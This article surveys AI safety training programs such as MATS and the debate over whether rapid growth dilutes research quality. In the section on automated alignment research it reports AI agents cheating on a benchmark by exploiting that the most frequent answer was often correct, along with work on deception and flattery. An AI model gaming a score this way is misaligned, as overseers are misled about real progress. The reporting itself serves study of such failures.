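# Quality versus quantity in AI safety training programs

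## What are AI safety training programs, and what are they accused of?

AI safety training programs are courses, bootcamps and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They take students, software engineers, academics and people changing careers. Their graduates join a small field of nonprofits, university groups, government institutes and safety teams inside AI companies. Most began in 2021 or later. The programs have grown fast, and since 2022 people in the field have disagreed about whether that growth helps the field.

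Training programs are one part of field-building, which means enlarging or strengthening a research field by recruiting, training, connecting and funding people rather than doing the research itself. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes fellowships, university groups, conferences, shared offices and grantmaking among its examples. An upskilling program is any course, bootcamp or fellowship that prepares people to work in the field.

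The usual argument for field-building is that a few people can bring many more into the field. BlueDot Impact, which teaches introductory courses with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses deserve credit for only a tenth of each of those careers, the seven staff have produced the equivalent of almost a hundred careers. The tenth is an assumption, because nobody knows how many of those people would have entered the field anyway.

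Much of what the programs try to teach is hard to write down. One example is research taste, the ability to judge which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing. It matters a good deal in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary academic science, according to Ryan Kidd's memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023). An experiment can work as designed and still be irrelevant to alignment, so the people who lead research need a threat model (an account of how AI would cause harm) and a theory of change (an account of how the research would help prevent it). Kidd, who is co-executive director of MATS, the largest full-time fellowship in the field, thinks people learn this best from a mentor, who gives quick feedback and knows many things that are never published.

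### From first course to first job

Newcomers usually begin with an introductory course such as BlueDot's, which consists of set readings and discussion in small online groups. A bootcamp often comes next. Well-known bootcamps such as ARENA and ML4Good fit practical training, much of it in machine learning, into a few days or weeks. Bootcamps are the easiest stage to copy because they need tutors who know machine learning, and Kidd pointed out that such tutors are abundant, unlike experienced alignment researchers.

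From this stage on, the trainee needs one of those researchers as a mentor. In part-time mentored research, people join a project alongside a degree or a job. SPAR, the biggest program of this kind, accepted about 300 applicants in its latest batch as of late 2025, roughly three times as many as MATS. The figure comes from a discussion under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), where Kidd also explained that SPAR is larger because remote, part-time programs without stipends are easier to grow. AI Safety Camp is similar, with small teams forming around a project leader's proposal.

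A fellowship is a selective program, lasting several months, in which a trainee does research under a mentor, usually full-time and with a stipend. Examples include MATS, Pivotal in London, and Astra, run by the Berkeley research center Constellation. AI companies have recently started their own fellowships. Anthropic has taken fellows since early 2025. Its researchers pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with their mentor. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship in April 2026 that gives fellows a stipend, mentoring and computing credits, but no access to the company's internal systems.

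| Fellowship | Length | People |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (summer 2026) | 446 fellows over four years; about 100 per cohort in late 2025 |
| Pivotal Research | 9 weeks | about 25 per cohort; 129 alumni of seven cohorts |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | more than 200 since early 2025 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 to February 2027 | pilot; no size in the announcement |

After the fellowship, fellows move on to a job or a grant. Former Pivotal fellows have joined the UK's AI Security Institute, think tanks and Google DeepMind, and others have started doctorates or founded organizations. Two field-building organizations, Kairos and Constellation, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows would go through training in 2026, which is a large number for such a young field.

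Few people go through every stage. Most programs state that applicants need no doctorate and no earlier publications in machine learning, as Joy Larkin notes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A strong engineer may go straight to a fellowship. The order is customary, and no institution enforces it.

### How a MATS cohort works

MATS began in 2021-22 as SERI MATS, a part-time project of Stanford students, and first took open applications in summer 2022. It used to call its trainees scholars and now calls them fellows.

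Selection starts with the mentors. Researchers at AI companies, nonprofits and government institutes apply to supervise, and a committee of experts rates them. Kidd says that MATS also makes "diversity picks" so that a cohort covers research agendas whose supporters disagree. Would-be fellows then apply to one or more tracks, such as alignment, security or governance. The first form takes an hour or two, and further stages follow. One of MATS's measures of technical ability is a score from CodeSignal, a commercial programming test. Applicants put much of their effort into finding the right supervisor. Pranjal Garg, who applied to several programs and then collected their project lists, describes this task in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) as reading mentor pages, project after project. The effort may be worthwhile, since Pivotal tells its applicants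 that a strong match with one mentor can often count for more than their overall background.

The summer 2026 MATS cohort ran for 12 weeks from June to August, in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. Fellows also had a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and with problems that stall the project. At Pivotal, a similar program, fellows meet one-on-one with their mentor each week and get separate weekly support from a research manager on project scope, obstacles and career plans.

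MATS deliberately kept those two roles apart. It brought in support staff in the winter of 2022-23, partly so that trainees could raise problems they would not take to their mentor, whose opinion strongly affects what happens to them next. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (MATS, 2023) describes other parts of the early design. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a research plan that named a threat model, a theory of change, and intended outputs with deadlines. Scholars shared an office with others under the same mentor, but MATS tried to mix the groups in housing and discussion sessions so that they would hear opposing views. It also advised scholars to "download but don't defer" when learning their mentors' opinions.

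After the 12 weeks, about three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue to a fully funded extension of six to twelve months, so most fellows train for closer to a year. In 2023 the extension lasted four months, and MATS justified it by saying that two months are sometimes too short to tell who is truly promising.

In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, and MATS added two tracks for it, one in biosecurity and one for people who want to found organizations or do field-building. The stipend stayed close to the summer rate, at $5,000 a month, while the computing budget nearly doubled to $8,000 a month. The next round, for winter 2027, is listed as the "MATS Residency" (Waudo, 2026, *MATS Residency Winter 2027*).

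MATS sorts the researchers it trains into three types. Iterators run experiments on existing research agendas, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage and support other people's research. BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, a podcast interview with Kidd, describes amplifiers as people who can bridge technical work and operations. Kidd says most MATS alumni who find jobs work as Iterators, but expects AI to replace or supplement more and more of that work, while growing organizations need more Amplifiers. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the discussion forum LessWrong, replied that the types may not be real and that they miss much of what matters about a researcher. Whoever is right, the distinction matters when judging quality, because a cohort can be full of excellent Iterators and have hardly anyone with the research taste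 to start a new agenda.

### How fast the field has grown

According to 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Counting organization by organization gives about 400 people in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical work and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. This kind of count misses academics who do safety research without using the label and includes some staff of broader institutes who work on other things, but the true figure is probably higher. No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to exist.

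It is harder to say how much of this the training programs caused, because language models became famous in the same years and would have drawn people in regardless. But in a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, more than 60% of the several hundred respondents listed a particular field-building project among the main reasons for their choice of career. 80,000 Hours takes this as evidence that field-building works. It is decent evidence, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and 80,000 Hours does field-building itself.

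Kidd thinks the field is growing too slowly. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd reports that applications to become a MATS fellow grow 1.8-fold each year and applications to mentor 2.2-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field grows only 1.25-fold. Kidd wants training programs and founders to make it possible for the field to grow ten to a hundred times larger within eight years. At the current 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%.

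### The case against growing fast

Others thought even the existing pace of growth was a mistake. In 2022 someone wrote what Kidd describes as an influential memo against "mass movement building" in AI safety. The author feared dilution, meaning that fast growth would lower the average quality of the field's people, ideas or discussion. Kidd opposes this argument, summarizes it in one sentence and doesn't name the author, so the original case may well have been more careful. Kidd cites the memo as one example of a wider aversion to growth, in which grantmakers held back young organizations, sometimes deliberately, and adds that the leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, "apparently unconcerned by dilution". Habryka replied that the companies' growth had been bad for the world, and that it is wrong to picture safety researchers as racing the companies in size.

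By May 2023 the criticism was common enough that MATS published a reply. MATS listed three complaints about programs like its own: that they produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs or training places, that they fed AI hype and led talented people to work on making AI more powerful, and that they diluted the field's thinking with views that were naive or too deferential. It called these "real and important concerns" and described its safeguards. Two and a half years later, Kidd was much less patient with the complaint about dilution and admitted to not really understanding it.

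The complaint about hype concerns trainees' effect on AI progress. The rest of the case against fast growth consists of three charges. The first is that newcomers keep proposing the same few weak ideas, as the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in a 2022 essay. The second is that fast growth has lowered the quality of the trainees and their research. The third, about absorption, is that the programs train more people than the field can supervise, employ or fund.

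People often make these charges together, but any of them can be true while the others are false. Newcomers might all start with the same bad ideas and still become good researchers after a mentor talks them out of those ideas. The average trainee could get worse while jobs stayed plentiful, if employers were expanding quickly and had money to spend. A program could also raise its standards every year and train excellent people for whom there are no jobs.

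## Do newcomers keep proposing the same ideas?

The criticism that newcomers repeat one another comes mainly from John Wentworth's 2022 essay *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*. He wrote it after a summer of training about a dozen people at MATS, and he called its contents subjective and tentative impressions.

The essay answers a proposal he sometimes heard, that funders should back nearly everyone who wants to try alignment research because the field has plenty of money. The proposal borrows from venture capital, where most investments fail and a few huge successes pay for the rest. Grantmakers call this approach hits-based funding. If alignment works the same way, the argument goes, the best few researchers achieve more than everyone else combined, and because funders are not good at spotting those few in advance, they should fund many people.

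Wentworth objects that this only works if the bets are uncorrelated, so that when one fails the others still have a chance. He guesses that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. The helper might interpret the inner workings of another AI, point out flaws in its plans, or help people design an aligned system. Newcomers who know less of the standard arguments suggest training an AI on human feedback, or fixing problems as they come up until none are left. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. Wentworth's own first idea was a variant of this.

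### Why he wanted more training

Wentworth estimates, from what he calls very limited data, that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to plausibly useful work. He thinks they get there faster if they look for holes in their own plans and argue with people who see the problem differently. He expected slower progress at organizations with one research agenda than at those with several, because working only on the details of a single approach slows people down.

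Wentworth's MATS trainees practiced criticizing plans. They argued in teams, and over three days they learned to predict the objections that Wentworth, and then the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, would raise. Most of them changed projects several times. By the end, Wentworth thought their ideas were about as good as those of a typical person three years further along, so he guessed the program had saved the median trainee about three years.

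Nobody measured this. Wentworth was judging his own teaching without a comparison group, and trainees who had practiced predicting his objections would naturally bring him ideas he objected to less.

Wentworth wanted to train many more people rather than turn newcomers away. The exercises in predicting objections were demanding to run, but he expected most of the other training to scale well. Yitz, a commenter, argued that a flawed first idea is a poor reason to refuse someone funding, since full-time work should help them improve sooner. Wentworth answered that funders should pay newcomers to get through the early years with training designed for that purpose, rather than hope that they mature as a side effect of doing research.

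### What correlation costs

This example uses invented numbers, not Wentworth's, to illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose 100 newcomers each have a separate idea with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If 75 of them instead share one idea, which succeeds or fails as a whole, the field has only 26 ideas, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^26, or 41%.

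| Newcomers | Separate ideas | Chance of the shared idea | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | none shared | 87% |
| 100, of whom 75 share an idea | 26 | 2% | 41% |
| 100, of whom 75 share an idea | 26 | 50% | 70% |
| 396, of whom 297 share an idea | 100 | 2% | 87% |

The last row shows that growth still helps when newcomers' ideas are correlated, although it is less efficient. Even if three-quarters of newcomers always share one idea, a field that recruits four times as many people gets back to 87%.

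The calculation's biggest omission is execution. Seventy-five people working on the same idea won't all do it equally well, and if the idea is sound but difficult, more attempts make it more likely that someone gets it to work. If success depended entirely on execution, duplicate ideas wouldn't lower the figure, and it would go back up to 87%. The calculation also assumes that people stick with their first idea, which most of Wentworth's trainees did not.

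### Replies to the 2022 essay

In a comment under Wentworth's essay, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, disagreed with the word "bad". He called the proposals for AI assistance reasonable directions, though nobody yet knew how to make any of them work. His objection was that newcomers offered them as solutions when they were "entire research topics unto themselves". Because the topics are so large, 75 people working on one of them may be trying 75 different things. Nicholas Kross, a newcomer, reported learning that his own ideas were topics rather than solutions after someone at a conference played the part of Wentworth and raised Wentworth's objections.

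Quintin Pope thought that alignment researchers dismissed potentially useful ideas too quickly, and often for the wrong reasons, because it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Pope's example was rewarding an AI for making people smile. Pope considered this a terrible idea that would probably fail, but had never seen a clear account of the mechanism by which it must fail. Wentworth replied that in such a young field nobody can prove that an idea will work or that it will fail. He thought most people should drop an idea that looks unlikely to work, while perhaps one or two keep at it so that the field continues to try varied approaches. They disagree about how far to trust an expert's judgment when no experiment can check it.

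Two other commenters worried about what mentors pass on. Radford Neal, a statistician, suggested that the field might need someone to notice that a standard objection is wrong, and that newcomers will find this harder if they hear the objection from a mentor in person than if they read it in a paper. Wentworth said he gave his trainees very little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He preferred them to look for flaws themselves, in a group of peers.

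Jan Kulveit, also an alignment researcher, was more worried about the exercise in predicting objections. He suspected that too many people already had a mental model of Yudkowsky, and that this had harmed alignment research on average by pushing them to think in a crude version of Yudkowsky's concepts. Wentworth said he had framed the exercise as modeling someone else to keep that person's views separate from the trainee's own. When he disagreed with trainees afterward, some told him they had predicted his objection, which implied they had considered it and still disagreed. He admitted that this was only indirect evidence.

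### Do extra researchers speed things up?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, doubted that a solution would come much sooner even if training got newcomers past their first ideas. In *AI alignment researchers don't (seem to) stack* (2023), Soares argues from experience that researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Each new person with the vision to lead research sets off in a new direction, so Wentworth's work, for example, does little to speed up Yudkowsky's. Assistants and support staff might make one leader twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and all of them failed.

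Soares offered a deliberately crude model in which every leader's approach succeeds, but only after 30 years of study. The first success then comes 30 years after the first leader starts, however many others join. In MATS's terms, more Iterators would help existing agendas somewhat, and more Connectors would start new agendas that each need 30 years.

Commenters replied that nobody knows how long any path is. If the time to success is random, with an average of 30 years and an equal chance of success in every year, then the expected wait for the first success among *n* independent researchers is 30/*n* years. Ten researchers would wait three years on average, the same as if their efforts had added up perfectly. Another commenter simulated projects of which a few were far more valuable than the rest, and found that the value of the best one grew roughly in proportion to the number of projects.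 The same commenter granted that Soares's point still holds if every path has some minimum length. For instance, if each path took at least ten years plus a random wait averaging 20 more, ten researchers would wait 12 years on average and a hundred would wait just over ten.

Others thought researchers could build on earlier work more than they do. Academic journals force authors to do this, whereas people on alignment forums enjoy reinventing concepts and gain status from it. Newcomers also save time by reading about approaches others have already tried.

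Wentworth finds beginners too alike, and Soares finds the few people who lead agendas too different from one another, so both complaints can be true. Organizations may be a third case, since *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* criticizes the newer alignment groups, such as Redwood and Anthropic, for having approaches that differ from MIRI's but are correlated with one another. If so, a program that sends its best trainees to these groups may preserve some of the sameness the trainees arrived with.

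### The streetlight and the physicists

In December 2024 Wentworth extended the complaint to the whole field. His postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, begins with the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is there. He thinks most alignment researchers similarly work on whatever is easy, whether or not it would help humanity survive. He takes this as given, links to his arguments elsewhere, and tries to explain how it happened.

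Wentworth's main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers who go through MATS or a similar program. Alice works on getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its overseers can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, sees no way forward, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue opposite sides so that a person can judge who is right. He produces some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. As this happens repeatedly, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth adds that people also flinch from a hard problem when they can't see where to begin, and justify their choice afterward.

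He blames recruitment, chiefly through the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. In his view the clubs bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, while progress on the core problems takes about the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD. The degree itself isn't required, and he has only an undergraduate degree. He would recruit physicists and let them form a community mostly apart from the existing field. In 2022 he thought a summer of training had saved people three years, but in the postmortem he writes that nothing seems to replace years of technical study.

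His account of recruitment doesn't fit MATS well. Only about 20% of the scholars in its previous four or so programs were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations and posts on X. These figures weaken the claim that student clubs explain what trainees work on, though they don't show that the scholars knew as much mathematics as a physicist.

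A later reviewer of the postmortem argued that much of this "streetlighting" is people rightly prioritizing tractable problems, and read the essay as a complaint that other people's taste differs from Wentworth's. Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who refuses to be distracted may spend years on a problem that turns out not to matter. The researcher Leo Gao noted that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth agreed but said that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. He made a partial exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which he thought might be on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

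He held up a theory conference called ILIAD as a model. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize it, shared some of his concerns but thought he had unfairly dismissed a lot of solid work.

A narrower complaint, that very little research is unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligent AI, is easier to defend. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, makes this argument without taking a position on whether the shortage is bad. It would be bad if Wentworth is right that the indirect work won't help, but nobody has settled that. Wentworth and Kidd also propose nearly opposite remedies. Kidd expects wider outreach to bring in people with new agendas.

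### Was helping AI align AI a bad idea?

The most common "bad idea" on the 2022 list has since become possible to test. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which nine AI agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did alignment research in parallel. They worked on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, which mirrors the problem of people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. Some of the work was done in the Anthropic Fellows Program, so a training program helped carry out the kind of project that Wentworth had listed as a beginner's mistake.

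A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

In the same experiment by Wen and colleagues, agents that chose their own directions soon crowded into a few approaches. When each agent started from a different assigned direction, the group kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Each group had only nine agents, and they were not human newcomers, but the result supports Wentworth's worry about sameness. It also suggests an easy remedy, which is to give participants different starting points without reducing their number. MATS does something like this when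 it picks mentors with conflicting agendas.

By August, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were working on faults in models' behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each agent took on one fault, such as deception or flattery of the user, and trained a model to reduce it. The agents succeeded on faults that public benchmarks can measure.

The verdict of "bad idea" was wrong if it meant that AI could not do useful alignment research. Hubinger's description of AI assistance as a research topic has held up better, because the topic became productive as models improved. The shared idea had a much better chance than the 2% in the earlier calculation. But Wentworth was asking for plans that would survive surprises from much more powerful systems, and success with today's models doesn't show whether this one would.

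The results give some reason for caution. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, mathematics and computer code. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. When they tried a leading method in Anthropic's production training, they could not distinguish any gain from noise. The agents also found ways to cheat. On the mathematics data, for example, one agent exploited the fact that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, which let it score well without solving the supervision problem.

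Both experiments used problems where a score shows whether a method worked. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to work on problems that have no such score. Until then, they would give agents the well-specified work and leave people the vaguer questions, which would also affect how many junior researchers the field needs.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), explains why the harder problems may not be solved so easily. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps show that the next one is safe. Nobody can safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so someone has to judge its safety from indirect evidence. People make systematic errors in such judgments, and agents that learn from human approval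 will tend to make the mistakes that people miss. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a misaligned system.

This could happen even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, which makes the problem worse because many studies that agree may then be weaker evidence than they seem. Bowkis and colleagues say human judgment is unreliable for some tasks, including deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, without good evidence for it. Mentors face the same difficulty when they tell newcomers that an idea is bad.

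## Has growth lowered the quality of trainees and their research?

The fullest public argument about dilution took place in November 2025, in the comments under Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Kidd runs a training program and acknowledged this conflict of interest. The main critic was Habryka, who has a lot of experience choosing whom to fund.

Kidd argues that wider outreach could well bring in better people than those already in AI safety, because most able people work on something else and until recently the field was hard to recognize as an academic subject. Outreach will also attract weaker candidates, but Kidd thinks later stages can filter them out. Grantmakers and selective programs such as ARENA and MATS can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and as a last resort funders can slow the growth. Even if the average researcher gets worse, Kidd expects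 the field to achieve more in total.

### When is a lower average worth it?

That last claim depends on how much newcomers reduce the output of existing researchers. In an example with invented numbers, 100 researchers each produce 10 units of useful work, and 100 newcomers who each produce 4 units join them. The average falls from 10 to 7, while the total rises from 1,000 to 1,400. The field is worse off only if the newcomers reduce the original researchers' output by more than 400 units, or 40%.

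Growth also takes up mentors' time. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 95% of that cohort's mentors would have had less time for their own projects if they had taken on an extra scholar. MATS has since added mentors faster than trainees. That cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, while MATS's *Summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. These counts don't show how much time each mentor gives, though.

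Fast growth could also cause the field to lose knowledge. One commenter compared it to Eternal September, early internet users' name for the time when newcomers began arriving too fast to learn the customs of online forums. If growth is slow enough, new people can absorb a field's knowledge and pass it on to the next arrivals, but it is hard to say how slow that is. If a field grows 25% a year and nobody leaves, a fifth of its members are always in their first year. At the 78% a year that Kidd's hundredfold target would require, the share is 44%.

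Some newcomers may do harm. A commenter who had helped MIRI recruit at workshops between 2018 and 2020 recalled one clear case of changing a participant's mind about AI safety. A few months later, the participant quit an unrelated job to work on making AI more powerful at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

The example also unrealistically assumes that everyone in a group produces the same amount. Rocket and colleagues believe that most of MATS's expected impact comes from its most promising applicants. If so, a small burden on the best people can matter more than a large drop in the average. Suppose ten of the original hundred produce 700 of the 1,000 units. If growth reduces those ten people's output by 60%, the field loses 420 units and the total falls, even though the other ninety produce as much as before.

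### Can programs keep their standards?

Habryka argued that programs cannot simply turn weak candidates away. People the field rejects often believe they deserved its money or its places, and in Habryka's view they then become adversaries of whoever is judging them. This makes almost every way of recognizing talent less reliable. In the worst case, capable groups try to make the field's judgment worse so that they can get in. Habryka's example was elite universities, which face pressure to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

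Habryka likened grant and program applications to a market for lemons. Used-car buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones (lemons) will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls. A grantmaker who can't tell serious applicants from people imitating them is in the same position as those buyers.

Kidd replied that rejected applicants had put little pressure on MATS to lower its standards, but acknowledged that this view might be naive and that the pressure might come later. Kidd also thought the universities' troubles were unfortunate but had not ruined them, and that AI safety was far from that point. However, the lack of complaints is weak evidence, because applicants who have learned to imitate strong ones get in and have no reason to complain.

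Kidd and Habryka were closer on whether selection works at all. Kidd offered to bet that participants in the larger, part-time SPAR have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows. Habryka readily agreed that MATS's selection was better than none. They disagree about whether that selection gets worse as more people learn what a fellowship is worth.

### Have MATS's fellows got better or worse?

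Kidd said that MATS had raised its bar with every program for four years. Habryka was astonished, because it seemed obvious to him that the median participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He had supposed that MATS knew this and accepted it in order to run larger cohorts.

Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd also said that job placements, CodeSignal scores and mentors' ratings of fellows had risen consistently, but had no charts ready to show.

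Acceptance rates can't show whether growth has lowered quality, because they depend on who applies. Habryka pointed out that a falling rate is what one would expect if more people were trying to game the process. The table below uses a hypothetical program that fills 100 places by picking at random among applicants who pass a test, which 90% of strong applicants and 10% of weak ones do. The applicant pools are invented, with sizes chosen to match MATS's two acceptance rates.

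| Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Acceptance rate | Strong people in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 82% |
| 100 | 2,200 | 4.3% | 29% |
| 767 | 1,533 | 4.3% | 82% |
| 1,500 | 800 | 4.3% | 94% |

A program that ranks its candidates can do better than this by taking only the top of the list, if the ranking still tracks ability among the top candidates. Kidd believes that most able people are outside the field, which would put MATS near the bottom of the table. Habryka's account of applicants would put it nearer the second row.

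Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors. In winter 2023-24 MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but individual mentors' rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. When the overall rate was about 15%, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. If so, MATS could have grown without lowering its standards much.

CodeSignal scores are harder to dismiss, but they measure general programming ability, which is only part of what a researcher needs. In the same winter cohort, 40% of scholars had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. The test therefore can't distinguish among those scholars, and it doesn't measure research taste. Habryka granted that recent fellows might be better at machine learning but said the extra skill mattered little.

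Habryka was more interested in the mentors' ratings and asked whether MATS had tracked them separately for each mentor. Habryka suspected that the average had risen because more mentors now wanted little besides machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct. More and more mentors care mainly about carrying out research, which Kidd considered a strength of the program.

This concession makes the ratings much weaker evidence of general quality. A rating measures how well a fellow did what their mentor wanted. If mentors who prize original theory are replaced by mentors who need fast experiments, the average rating can rise while fellows get worse at theory. Comparing ratings by the same mentor over several cohorts would remove some of this effect, though a mentor's priorities can also change.

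Some of MATS's questions to mentors are less sensitive to this. In winter 2023-24, mentors evaluated 56 scholars and thought 77% could publish as first author at a top conference, 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a new safety research organization. These are still predictions, made by people who had mostly chosen the scholars themselves.

Kidd thought Habryka was really noticing a shift from theoretical to empirical research. The share of fellows strongly inclined to create new agendas, whom MATS calls Connectors, seemed to have fallen, but their number had generally grown with the program. If that is right, a visitor to MATS would be less likely to meet an original thinker in any given conversation, even though the program was training more of them.

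### Do fellows understand the risk they work on?

Habryka's most specific accusation was that half of the participants finishing MATS couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Kidd said this was incorrect, and added that fellows probably spent much more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy than they had three years earlier, which Kidd considered a good thing. MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few people engaged with them. Another commenter suspected that fellows were too busy competing for extension funding to take part. Both Kidd and Habryka relied on personal impressions.

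Simon Lermen, who attended MATS 4.0 in summer 2023 and MATS 8.0 two years later, called Habryka's claim "sadly somewhat true". He said that some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, although most were very concerned about it. In a poll he ran, a significant minority had pre-ordered Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly, and said the earlier cohort had more people who were very impressive but also more who were very incompetent.

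Lermen also wrote that people with a strong focus on existential risk were the exception in both cohorts, which makes it harder to blame growth between the two. But entry requirements did change. Lermen had to take an online AI safety course before MATS 4.0 but not before 8.0, and in 2023 MATS had described its demand for background knowledge as a deliberate barrier to people who cared only about AI careers. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is by someone the OpenAI safety team's stream accepted for autumn 2026 with no machine learning or AI safety experience on their resume. This is a single case, and a resume is a poor guide to how someone did on a mentor's tests.

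Several commenters offered explanations that don't assume applicants are gaming anything. One thought that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that once most of them had taken part, later cohorts had to come from people with less background. Such a decline would slow when the backlog ran out, whereas the one Habryka describes would continue.

Another commenter suggested that early fellows were worse on average but more varied, so their cohorts produced more outstanding people. They called this mostly armchair reasoning, but it fits what Lermen saw. It also reconciles much of the other evidence, since higher minimum standards would raise coding scores and average ratings without adding outstanding people.

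Lermen wanted MATS to give applicants a closed-book test on alignment, with questions such as why training an AI by reward might make it seek power. Lermen also thought someone who understood the problem but had no technical skill was worth more than a skilled person who didn't understand it. A commenter replied that this might have been true early on, but that most senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out. The commenter said execution had become the bottleneck and had also become harder, because alignment experiments need increasingly complex training setups. Others answered that senior researchers have for years had more projects than time, and that the field still lacks ideas likely to solve alignment.

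Both sides may be right, because a good project idea is much easier to find than a plan that would solve the whole problem. But the argument from execution has quickly weakened, now that AI agents can carry out well-specified alignment projects like the one Wen and colleagues gave them. Kidd had predicted that such a change might lead mentors to value strategic knowledge again.

The same commenter also argued that people can build good research tools out of curiosity or pride in their work, without believing in existential risk. Another replied that curious and proud engineers will find building powerful AI more satisfying, and that an early-career program has little influence over its graduates except through their motivation. The first commenter later conceded that mentors may choose people who will finish a project, without much thought about what they do next, and that MATS could correct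 for this. With so many applicants, it could probably do so without giving up much technical skill.

### How well does selection predict performance?

Kidd's case relies on programs recognizing good candidates, and there is little evidence on how well they do it. The clearest test comes from a neighboring field, effective altruism. McCurdy and Woodside studied Yale's introductory program, which interviewed applicants and scored them on six qualities. They compared admitted applicants' scores with their later engagement, on a scale from dropping out to becoming president of the student group.

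McCurdy and Woodside found no sign that the interviews put people in the right order. Across four cohorts, the rank correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean the order was exactly right and 0 that it was no help. Yale had advised other groups to be selective, and they tentatively withdrew that advice for groups with room for more people.

Commenters objected that the study left out everyone Yale had rejected, a problem known as range restriction. Among professional basketball players, for example, height has little to do with pay, but teams are still right to prefer tall players. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had admitted most of the people they interviewed for the two spring cohorts, so scores in those cohorts still varied a good deal. They couldn't follow the rejected applicants, who almost never got involved with the group.

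The cohorts were also tiny. With about 15 people, a correlation has to be around 0.5 or more to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from interviewing. An effective altruism group at the London School of Economics repeated the exercise and also found no link between total scores and engagement. Its total scores did predict how well people contributed to discussions, and the group thought that weighting the parts of the score differently would help. In both cases the outcome was participation in a student group, which is very different from research.

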